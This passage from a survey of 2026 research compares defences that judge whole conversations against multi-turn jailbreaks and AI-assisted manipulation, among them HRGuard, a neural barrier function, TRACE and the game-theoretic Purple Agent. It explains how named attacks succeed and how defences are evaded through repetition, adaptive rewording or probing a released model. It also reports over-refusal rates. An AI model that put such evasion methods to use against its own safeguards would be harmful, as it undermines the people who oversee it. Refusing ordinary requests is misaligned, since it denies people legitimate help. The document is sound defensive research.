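*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests a safeguard that considers the whole conversation. It protects people from anyone who wants to manipulate them with an AI's help, whereas most conversation-level defences protect the model from its user. The same topic can call for opposite responses. For example, an AI should refuse to tell someone how to make a partner keep secrets, but it should advise someone whose partner demands secrecy.

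HRGuard adds two checks, or gates, around a model. The pre-gate reads the user's requests so far, before the model replies. The post-gate reads the model's reply before it reaches the user. In both cases, another language model looks for signs of manipulation, such as isolating someone from friends or asking for money. HRGuard adds these signs up, with more weight for serious ones, and subtracts points for refusals and protective advice. The result is the turn's risk score, rₜ. It also keeps a running total:

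cₜ = max(0, 0.85cₜ₋₁ + rₜ).

A gate stops the conversation if the turn's score rₜ reaches 5, if the running total cₜ reaches 6, or if it detects one of several especially serious signs. For example, three successive turns that each score 3 would pass on their own, but the running total rises from 3 to 5.55 to 7.72, so the gate stops the conversation at the third turn.

Tan and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 synthetic five-turn conversations. In half of them the user wanted to manipulate someone, and in the other half the user was a possible victim. The table shows how often the models helped the manipulators, averaged over all eight.

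| Safeguard | Manipulators who got harmful help |
|---|---|
| None | 78.9% |
| General instruction to be safe | 52.9% |
| Pre-gate only | 13.0% |
| Post-gate only | 10.1% |
| Both gates | 0.0% |

Each gate's average includes one model on which the gate failed. The pre-gate made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B, and the post-gate made none to Qwen2.5 14B. Without these two cases, the averages would be about 4.5% for the pre-gate and 0.2% for the post-gate. Tan and colleagues have no firm explanation for either failure. A company would therefore have to test the gates on its own model, and using both would give it some protection if one failed.

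Half of the conversations used paraphrased requests that hid the user's aim behind indirect wording. Tan and colleagues compared these with the direct versions for four of the models, not including the two on which a gate had failed. Averaged over these four, the rates of harmful help were:

| Safeguard | Direct requests | Paraphrased requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| General instruction to be safe | 36.1% | 50.5% |
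| Pre-gate only | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Post-gate only | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For individual models, the pre-gate let through between 5.2% and 11.6% of the paraphrased requests, and the post-gate at most 0.4%. This makes sense because a user can disguise the purpose of a request, but a useful reply still has to contain the manipulative plan or message, which the post-gate can detect. However, Tan and colleagues wrote the paraphrases in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker would see the refusal, change the wording and try again.

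The results also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini scored the final conversations and also supplied the scores that triggered the gates, so the gates were removing much of what the same model would later have counted as harmful. Tan and colleagues had three other models score the final conversations again. These rates cover all conversations, including those with possible victims:

| Judge of the final conversations | Harmful help without gates | With both gates |
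|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.2% | 71.8% |

The gates help according to three of the four judges, though those three give different estimates of how large the problem was without them. The Llama model gives the opposite result, apparently because it often counts refusals as harmful help. Its result should probably be discounted, since it makes little sense and comes from the smallest of the judges for which a size is given. Human labels were an imperfect check too, since two people who labelled 160 items agreed only moderately on which ones contained harmful help.

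HRGuard's memory of earlier turns may have contributed little because the test conversations became openly manipulative so quickly. The post-gate usually stopped a conversation by the second turn, and a version that evaluated each turn separately triggered about as often as the full one.

A real romance fraud is much slower. If every turn had the same score r, the running total would approach r/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7r, so it would never reach the threshold of 6 with scores below 0.9. Weeks of friendly messages would score close to zero. A company could lower the threshold, but it would then stop more conversations between people who are simply fond of each other.

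In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues also told HRGuard which users were manipulators, and it let possible victims through without checking them. HRGuard would not have this information about real users. When the researchers removed it for two models, the gates caught just as many manipulators but wrongly blocked 7.6% of possible victims with one model and 5.2% with the other. A wrongly blocked victim would be refused advice when they most need it.

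HRGuard suits the way syndicates mostly use AI now, in which a worker asks a commercial chatbot for help. Even in these cases, a request to translate a warm message may contain no sign of the fraud. The researchers did not test HRGuard on an agent that talks to the victim directly, like the one in the week-long experiment.

The gates are also separate from the model, so they work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on. A chatbot company can require them for all its users, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can leave the gates out. Six of the eight models in the HRGuard tests were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves.

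## Defenders that judge the whole conversation

The romance-baiting messages that commercial filters missed look mostly harmless one at a time, and so do the messages in many attacks on models. Suppose someone asks when a jeweller's shop closes, what kind of alarm it has and when the owner goes on holiday. Each question is innocent by itself, but together they suggest a burglary, and a filter that checks each message separately can't detect that.

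*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) formally defines detection over a whole conversation. At each turn, a detector scores the risk of the conversation so far, and it raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The alarm has to be early as well as accurate, since it is little use after the model has given a harmful answer. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) therefore measures time to detection, and points out that much current testing still scores single turns.

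In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested single-message filtering on AI agents that can use software tools. An automated attacker spread each harmful task over several turns and adjusted its messages when the agent refused. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that checks each user message for signs of an attack, reduced the harmful work done by the model Qwen3-Next by only 3.8% in English. OpenAI's moderation service, which also checked the agent's replies, reduced it by 12.5%. A general safety instruction reduced it by 38.9%, perhaps because the agent applied the instruction with the whole conversation in view.

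The neural barrier function and TRACE are defences that try to judge the whole conversation. Unlike HRGuard, both protect the model from its user.

### The neural barrier function

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, by Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), borrows from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as robots within safe limits. It treats a conversation as a system whose state changes with every user message. The defence is meant to keep the conversation away from states in which the model gives harmful answers.

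An existing embedding model first turns the query at turn k into a list of 768 numbers, uₖ. A small neural network f then combines it with the previous state to produce the new one:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), with x₀ = 0.

The state xₖ is also a list of 768 numbers. To make it informative, the researchers trained f together with another network that uses the state and the query to predict the embedding of the model's reply.

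They also had GPT-4o score every reply in the training conversations from 1 to 5, where 5 means unsafe. A further network learned to predict this score before the model replies. The function h compares the predicted probability of an unsafe reply with that of the most likely safe score:

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(5) − max{P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4)}.

The filter blocks the query if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin the developer chooses.

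Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% to scores 1 to 5. Then h is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the filter blocks the query even though a safe reply is more likely than not. If the probabilities are instead 50% for a score of 1, 40% for a score of 5 and 10% for the other three combined, h is −0.10. If the margin is small, this query passes even though its predicted risk is higher. The rule favours queries for which the network concentrates probability on one safe score.

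The filter is very small, at about 115 million weights. The update uses the user's queries but not the model's replies, so the filter is easy to put in front of any model. But the same queries produce the same state whether the model answered them carefully or carelessly.

### What invariant safety promises

A model's latest reply may be harmless but leave the conversation in a state where one more query will get a harmful answer. Similarly, a car can be on the road but going too fast for the next bend, so the driver has to keep to speeds at which every coming bend is manageable.

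Hu and colleagues call a model invariantly safe if there is a set of safe replies from which every reasonable next query leads to another reply in the set. A conversation that starts inside the set is then still inside it after one turn, and therefore after two, and so on. The barrier function expresses this condition in terms of the state:

φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η,

where the maximum covers every reasonable next query u. If φ is negative, no such query should be able to obtain a harmful answer. The researchers prove that a model is invariantly safe if φ is negative at every turn and would remain negative after the worst possible query.

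The training builds in some of this foresight by penalising the network when h is too high for the next query as well as the current one, except near the end of an attack, when it may be too late to make the conversation safe. One attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 38.5% of the time without this extra penalty and 13.5% of the time with it.

The proof, however, concerns the learned networks, which Hu and colleagues fitted to about 5,300 attack conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If h gives a low value to a query that produces a harmful answer, the proof still holds, but the user gets the answer. The filter also can't examine every reasonable query. The researchers assume that known attack methods supply the worst ones, and in use the filter evaluates only the query that arrives. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply a similar idea to a model's internal state as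 it writes each token. They state that their guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended kind of safety.

A statistical guarantee avoids this dependence but has a different weakness. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) keeps a running score for each conversation and halts the conversation when the score reaches a threshold set from a sample of known attacks. To stop at least 90% of attacks with a sample of 99, for example, it uses the least strict threshold that halts 90 of the 99 in time. This guarantee holds even if the score is bad at detecting attacks, although a bad score will also halt many harmless conversations. But the guarantee requires new attacks to come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who changes tactics within a conversation can still meet this condition, but one who invents a new method after studying the defence does not.

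The barrier function's guarantee is uncertain, but it reduced attack success on models much newer than the one that supplied its training data. The table uses the attacks' published names, and its last row gives refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 35.5% | 4.0% | 54.0% | 11.0% |
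| Crescendo | 35.0% | 15.0% | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Opposite-day | 32.5% | 10.5% | 25.0% | 13.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.2% | 12.2% | 3.5% | 7.4% |

The filter's usual training data included all three kinds of attack, so these figures show that it carried over to new models, but not whether it would carry over to new attacks. It stopped most ActorAttack conversations with Claude but hardly affected Crescendo.

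### How TRACE reads a conversation

The barrier function reduces a conversation to numbers that nobody can interpret. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, released in August 2026) instead trains a small Llama model to write out its assessment in words before each reply, and the user sees only the reply.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a fixed set of 11. Some concern social pressure, such as a false claim of authority, while others concern patterns that emerge over several turns. The model then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user and the best case for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It combines these into a risk score, which determines what it does:

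| Risk score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but harmless | Answer |
| 3 | Heading towards harm | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised request for harmful content | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Decline |

Answering with caution means giving general information without details that would bring a hostile user closer to their goal. The questions about the jeweller's shop might come from a burglar or from someone arranging its insurance. If both seem plausible, the model can explain how shop alarms work without discussing how to defeat one.

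The two plausibility scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the model can distinguish a conversation that fits both readings from one with little evidence for either. Miah and colleagues found that among turns with a middling hostile score of 5 or 6, the model went from mostly declining to mostly answering as the innocent score rose from 2 to 8.

The model also detected manipulation more often as attacks progressed. It found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the share in harmless conversations stayed near zero. Part of this increase may be because some attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, which would leave a larger share of conversations in which the model had already detected the danger.

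### Training data and rewards

Much of TRACE's training data came from published attack methods. Miah and colleagues used five of them to generate 4,000 attack conversations, pairing attacking and defending models in several combinations. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. The attacks pursued 300 harmful requests, and the researchers reserved 120 of these for the final test.

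Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct assessment for each turn. Two graduate students independently labelled a sample of 200 turns. They agreed closely with each other on which action to take (0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less closely with Claude (0.81 and 0.82). When the right action was to decline, the researchers replaced any harmful reply with a safe refusal.

The model first learned to imitate 12,500 of these examples. In a second stage, it wrote eight drafts for each of another 5,700, and reinforcement learning made the better drafts more likely. The reward has three parts:

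R = 0.3 × R(risk) + 0.2 × R(signs) + 0.5 × R(behaviour).

R(risk) is 1 if the risk score is correct, −0.2 if it is one point too high, −0.4 if it is one point too low, and −1 for a larger error. The penalty is twice as large for underestimating the danger by one point as for overestimating it by one point. When there are signs to find, R(signs) is the number correctly identified minus half the number missed or invented, all divided by the number present, with a minimum of −1.

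R(behaviour) depends mainly on whether another language model judges that the reply suits the correct action. If the model should have declined, the judge separately checks whether the model refused, whether it gave useful information and how harmful the content was. A smaller part, with a weight of 0.2, depends on whether the model's declared action matches its own risk score.

Suppose a turn should receive a risk score of 4 and contains three signs of manipulation. In one draft, the defender identifies two of the signs, gives a score of 3 and writes a cautious answer that contains some useful and mildly harmful information. In another draft, it identifies all three, gives a score of 4 and refuses.

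| Part of the reward | Weight | Cautious answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.3 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Signs of manipulation | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 0.5 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | −0.05 | 1 |

The cautious draft gets 1 for matching its action to its score, but −1/3 for a reply that should have been a refusal. Its behaviour reward is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1/3), or about −0.07. Training makes the refusal more likely.

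The same refusal to a harmless request would get −1, the lowest score for a reply, and so would a harmful answer. The model therefore can't earn a high reward by refusing whenever a subject seems sensitive.

### Seven attacks on the same model

Miah and colleagues compared TRACE with other defences on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the 120 reserved requests and seven kinds of multi-turn attack. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded:

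| Attack | No defence | Barrier function | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The barrier function held against ActorAttack and ICON but failed almost completely against X-Teaming, Chain of Attacks and FITD. Its training data doesn't explain this pattern, since it included Crescendo, against which the barrier function did poorly, but not ICON, against which it did very well. X-Teaming and ActorAttack both plan their conversations in advance, yet the barrier function held only against ActorAttack. A developer could therefore not have predicted from its success against one attack how it would do against another.

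The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the barrier function, because Miah and colleagues ran it with no safety margin. In Hu's own tests on an older Llama model, the barrier function reduced Crescendo's success rate from 45.0% to 36.0% with no margin, and to 18.0% with a margin of 0.001. Adding a margin might have narrowed TRACE's lead, though it would also have blocked harmless requests more often.

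TRACE also worked against FITD and AMA, the two attacks absent from its training, but less well. It reduced their success by 75% and 60% respectively relative to the undefended model, compared with 77% to 98% for the five attacks it had trained on. On AMA, it did better by only one request out of 120 than STAIR, a defence that reasons about safety but was trained only on single messages.

When Miah and colleagues adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3 to consider every turn, attacks still succeeded 55.1% of the time, so reading the whole conversation was not enough by itself. TRACE's advantage seems to come from training on how attacks develop, although the experiment doesn't show how much the list of signs and the two readings each contributed. The same training also worked on another model, Qwen3-8B, reducing average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%.

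### Refusals of harmless requests

Miah and colleagues checked for over-refusal by measuring how often each defended model fully answered the harmless requests in XSTest and in PHTest, a larger but similar set of 2,077 prompts.

| Defence | Average attack success | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, whole conversation | 55.1% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
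| Barrier function | 50.6% | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

TRACE answered almost as many harmless requests as the undefended model did, while STAIR often refused because of a word or subject alone. These tests used single prompts, so they don't show how TRACE treats a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject, such as a novelist's research for a crime story. A defender that looks for gradual escalation is most likely to be wrong in that case.

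Miah and colleagues also trained a version with a simpler reward, based mainly on harmfulness, and left the sensitive but harmless conversations out of the second stage. By attack success alone, this version was the best defence in the study, with rates of 0.8% for X-Teaming and 3.3% for Chain of Attacks, far below the full version's. But refusals on PHTest rose from 7.0% to 36.7%.

The barrier function makes the same trade-off easier to see, because a developer can adjust it by changing the margin η. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3 8B:

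| Margin η | ActorAttack success | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 7.8% | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 7.5% | 8.7% | 31% |
| 0.0005 | 5.5% | 9.6% | 32% |
| 0.001 | 4.0% | 9.6% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 13.0% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 24.3% | 47% |

The researchers recommend a margin of 0.0005, since stricter settings add little safety. But tests built from sensitive requests understate how often the filter blocks harmless questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 46.7% with a margin of 0.001. The researchers counted every blocked question as wrong, so the filter must have blocked about 29% of the questions the model would have answered correctly. The recommended margin lies between two tested settings at which the model lost 9% and 15% of its correct answers. The filter learned from conversations,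 so an exam question without context is probably too unfamiliar for it to classify with confidence.

TRACE had no comparable effect on general ability. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, fell from 43.8% to 43.5%. However, it adds an assessment before each reply, which takes about 250 tokens in an ordinary conversation and about 520 during an attack.

### What a successful attack costs

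The attack success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. Miah and colleagues therefore calculate a cost per success:

c = b / ASR,

where b is the average effort spent on each request, including those that never yield a harmful answer, and ASR is the attack success rate. Effort can mean turns, attempts or rounds of revision, depending on the attack.

A test with single-message attacks provides convenient numbers. An automated attacker had ten attempts at each request. Against the undefended Llama model it needed 3.5 attempts on average and succeeded with 90.8% of requests. Against TRACE it used 8.0 attempts and succeeded with 38.3%. The costs are

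3.5 / 0.908 ≈ 3.9 attempts per success without TRACE, and

8.0 / 0.383 ≈ 20.9 attempts per success with it.

With TRACE, a successful attack required about 5.4 times the resources. For the multi-turn attacks, Miah and colleagues report increases from 3.1 times for AMA to 122 times for ICON. The barrier function increased the resources needed by 31 times for ICON but only 1.1 times for Chain of Attacks.

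The largest multiples are very uncertain. ICON succeeded against TRACE with only two of the 120 requests, so one more success would have lowered the multiple to about 81, and one fewer would have raised it to about 244.

Even a defense that multiplies the cost of an attack may also fail to deter attackers if each attempt is cheap. If an attempt costs 10 cents, TRACE raises the price of a harmful answer from about 39 cents to $2.09. That might discourage a casual user, but not a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from the answer.

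TRACE also protects less well against an attacker who can try repeatedly. In the single-message test, the attacker succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. These figures are close to what a constant 5% or so chance per attempt would produce, so the success rate showed no sign of levelling off. If that chance stayed the same, the attacker would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.383)³, or about 77%, of requests within 30 attempts. The true figure could be lower, because the hardest requests may never yield a harmful answer.

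### Time to first failure

Two defenders can have the same success rate after ten attempts even though one usually fails at once and the other only near the end. Talokar and colleagues distinguish them by borrowing from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. They record the first attack strategy that succeeds with each request. D(s) is the share of requests for which the attacker has succeeded within s strategies. Adding up this share over the whole budget gives a single number, here for ten strategies:

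D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10).

A higher total means that the defender fails earlier or more often. Suppose attacks eventually succeed on 40% of requests against each of two defenders. The total is 10 × 0.4 = 4 for a defender that fails on all of those requests at the first strategy, and 0.4 for one that fails on them only at the tenth.

The same calculation works for TRACE's single-message test, with attempts in place of strategies. If a request that never succeeds counts as ten attempts, the total is 10, minus the average number of attempts, plus the final success rate. That is 10 − 3.5 + 0.908 ≈ 7.4 for the undefended model and 10 − 8.0 + 0.383 ≈ 2.4 for TRACE.

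Talokar and colleagues applied their method to five models from late 2025, each acting as an agent with software tools. The attacker could try up to ten strategies per request, each for up to ten turns. The middle columns show how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, scored out of 100.

| Agent | Task score, single request | Task score, multi-turn attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
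| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

The success rates are averages over two equal halves of the test, one of which named the tools the agent should use. Part of the increase from single requests to multi-turn attacks comes from extra tries, because the researchers kept the best score from up to ten strategies.

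Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant agent here, but in Hu's tests ActorAttack succeeded against it more often than against GPT-5. A model's ranking depends on the attack and on whether the model is writing text or using tools. The figures show that multi-turn attacks still worked on leading systems at the end of 2025. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures don't show how often the attacks work on the newest ones.

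### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to these results is that the attacks were not tailored to the defenses. In the TRACE comparison, attacking models rephrased their messages after refusals, but Miah and colleagues ran each attack as its inventors had designed it, without adjusting it to exploit TRACE's weaknesses.

Miah and colleagues acknowledge that the written assessment, which makes TRACE's decisions easy to inspect, also "presents a potential attack surface". Someone who knows its format could try to insert text that changes the assessment, or choose messages that avoid the 11 signs. They have published the list of signs and released the model, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and study its assessments for weaknesses.

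Hu and colleagues tested an attack that used the barrier function's output, h. For each turn, the attacker generated three queries and sent the one with the highest h. Attack success against the defended GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But the filter is more likely to block queries with a high h. An attacker trying to get past it would look for queries with a low h that still lead to harmful answers, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well the filter resists deliberate evasion.

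Even attackers who know nothing about a defence do much better when they can try again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested simpler defences with a fixed set of prompts and then with an attacker that had ten tries. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Defence | Fixed prompts | Ten tries |
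|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The attacker saw the defended model's replies but nothing else about the defence. When the researchers hid the replies, the attacker still succeeded with 41 of 100 requests against the strongest defence. Most of the increase therefore came from repetition, not from learning how the defence worked.

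Attackers who adapt to a defence can be far more effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. TRACE and the barrier function were not among the 12, but their reported rates come from the kind of testing that had made those defences look strong, so TRACE's 14.5% is best treated as its failure rate against attackers who have not prepared for it.

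A company that runs its own model can limit repeated attacks, for example by suspending an account after several declined requests. This would help less against someone who has already found a working attack on a private copy and needs only one attempt on the company's service.

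## Defenders that anticipate the attacker's next moves

The barrier function and TRACE evaluate a conversation up to the current message. A defender could also consider how an attacker would use each possible reply. The steered defender suggested alongside Dialogue Action Tokens would do this but has not been tested. The most developed example is the Purple Agent, which Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu of New York University describe in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. The Purple Agent both attacks and defends, combining the roles of the red and blue teams in security exercises.

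### The game

Han and Zhu treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender who take turns. Both see every message and reply so far. The game ends in a safe interaction, a block, or a jailbreak, in which the attacker obtains a harmful answer. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1. The other two outcomes give both players 0.

After the attacker's opening message, each round starts with the defender's reply. The attacker reads it and then chooses the next message. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: one side commits itself first, and the other responds to what it sees. The defender therefore has to judge each possible reply a by the attacker's best response to it, BR(a), and choose

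a* = the reply a that maximises v(h, a, BR(a)).

Here v is the defender's value, the payoff it ends up with if both sides play as well as they can from then on.

According to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have already used games like this to plan patrols. In these games, the defender has a limited number of guards and commits to a pattern of protection, which may be random. The attacker observes the pattern and then picks a target.

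### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction finds the values by starting with the final outcomes, whose payoffs are known. At the last decision, the player chooses the option with the best payoff, and that payoff becomes the value of the position. The calculation then moves back one decision at a time to the present.

Han and Zhu illustrate this with a disguised harmful request. The defender can answer it, refuse it, or politely decline and offer a safer related subject. Answering loses immediately, and refusing ends the game safely. Redirecting also looks safe, but it keeps the conversation going, and the attacker can build a follow-up question on the subject the defender offered. If the defender answers that question, the jailbreak succeeds one turn later. A defender that considered only its present reply would treat refusing and redirecting as equally safe.

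Strictly speaking, though, the game doesn't support this conclusion. After redirecting, a defender that played perfectly would refuse the follow-up question and get 0, the same payoff as refusing at the start. Redirecting is worse only if the defender might make a mistake later. If it wrongly answered the follow-up 30% of the time, redirecting would have an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, compared with 0 for refusing. Language models do make such mistakes, so the warning about redirection is a good one, but it depends on the possibility of mistakes, which the formal game leaves out.

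### The local equilibrium and the simulation

Nobody can work backwards through every possible conversation, because there are far too many messages. Han and Zhu therefore look only at messages close in meaning to the attacker's current one. They write v₁(h) for the attacker's actual result, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and v̄₁(h) for the average result of nearby messages. The conversation is in a local equilibrium if v₁(h) is 0 and

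v̄₁(h) ≤ v₁(h) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In words, the attack has failed, and slightly different versions of it would nearly always fail too. If the attack has failed but many similar messages would have worked, they call the situation "fragile safety".

Suppose that 60% of nearby messages would succeed. The average is then 0.6, and the defender was lucky that the attacker chose one that fails. If only 5% would succeed, the average is 0.05, which satisfies the condition for a tolerance of 0.05. This condition is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium, in which the attacker has no better move at all. One nearby message in 20 still works, so an attacker who tried 20 of them at random would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of at least one success.

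The Purple Agent looks for dangerous areas using a search method from robotics that grows a tree of possible paths from a starting point. After each harmless reply, it generates messages that an attacker might send next and tries them on the model. It keeps one memory of the messages that get a harmful answer and another of real attacks that succeeded. The agent blocks any new message that is very close in meaning to anything in either memory.

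The working system is therefore simpler than the theory. It keeps a list of dangerous messages and uses simulation to extend it, rather than comparing the long-term values of answering, refusing and redirecting.

### What the experiments support

Han and Zhu tested the Purple Agent against an automated attacker that used the same kind of search. One version of the attacker explored freely, and the other concentrated on the paths that had worked best in trial runs. The table gives the number of successful attacks in 100 queries, averaged over five runs.

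| Model | Free search, no defence | Free search, Purple Agent | Guided search, no defence | Guided search, Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The Purple Agent reduced the number of successful attacks in every case, by between 20% and 79%. Against the guided search on DeepSeek-V3, it helped less as the attacker got more queries. It prevented 71% of successful attacks with 50 queries, 62% with 100, and 50% with 200 (from 79.0 to 39.4).

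It is less clear that anticipation produced these gains. Across the eight comparisons in the table, about 63% of the agent's blocks came from its memory of attacks that had already succeeded, and 37% from simulated ones. Han and Zhu did not report results for a version without simulation, so memory of past attacks alone might account for much of the improvement.

The evidence for a local equilibrium is also indirect. On a two-dimensional map of the successful attacks, isolated points replaced dense clusters once the Purple Agent was active, and Han and Zhu take this as confirmation of the equilibrium. But a rule that blocks anything similar to an earlier success would also scatter the remaining successes, even if the attacker still had plenty of good moves elsewhere.

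The test also favored the defender, because the attacker searched in the same way that the defender simulates. A person or a different program might send messages that the simulation never generates. The tests also included no legitimate users. Han and Zhu see it as a sign of precision that the agent blocked only about 19 messages in the longest guided test, but this is weak evidence of how often it would block an innocent question.

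### Adding a cost for refusals

Leaving out legitimate users is also a problem for the theory. The defender in the Purple Agent's game loses only when an attack succeeds and can refuse any number of messages without penalty, so refusing every message guarantees the best possible payoff. This strategy also satisfies the condition for a local equilibrium, with a tolerance of zero. Patrol games don't have this flaw because there are fewer guards than targets, so protecting one place leaves another exposed.

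The obvious repair is to charge the defender for refusing a legitimate user. As an illustration, suppose that a successful attack does 100 units of harm and that refusing a legitimate user costs 1. If the defender continues to answer a hostile user, there is a 0.3 chance that the attack eventually succeeds. With p as the probability that the user is hostile, the expected costs are

continuing: p × 0.3 × 100 = 30p, and

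refusing: (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p.

The defender should continue if p is below 1/31, or about 3.2%, and refuse if p is above it, because continuing and refusing have the same expected loss at that point. When p is 1%, the expected loss is 0.3 for continuing and 0.99 for refusing. When p is 5%, it is 1.5 for continuing and 0.95 for refusing.

Redirection is a third option. Suppose a legitimate user who is redirected loses only 0.2, because they still get part of what they wanted, and a hostile user's chance of success falls to 0.1.

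| Probability that the user is hostile | Continue | Redirect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.18 | 0.90 |

Redirecting is now the best choice when p is between about 1% and 7.4%. But if redirecting left the attacker's chance of success at 0.3, it would always be worse than continuing. Look-ahead is useful because it can estimate how each reply changes that chance, which is hard to tell from the reply alone.

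Simulation can't supply the other number, the probability p that the user is hostile. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, a pattern of messages has to be about 33 times as common among hostile users as among others for p to reach 3.2%. Sometimes no such pattern exists. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out that identical wording cannot by itself reveal different intentions. A defender can sometimes learn more by asking. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests models that protect people from social engineering, and lets the defender continue, verify, warn or stop at each checkpoint. Verifying a claim may change p before the defender has to choose whether to continue, warn or stop.

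A refusal also harms some users more than others. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with hacking, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Someone protecting a network during an attack may lose far more from a refusal than someone who is just curious. If the loss from a refusal were 10 units instead of 1, the defender should continue until p reached 25%.

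### Replies that reveal little

A refusal can also help an attacker by showing which version of a request the model detected. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, built a defender meant to withhold this information. It keeps a record of the conversation and decides at each turn whether to monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate. A misdirecting reply looks helpful but contains nothing harmful, so the attacker may waste time on it. One AI agent estimates how suspicious the conversation is and slows it down, a second writes the misdirecting replies, a third analyses the record, and a fourth chooses the response.

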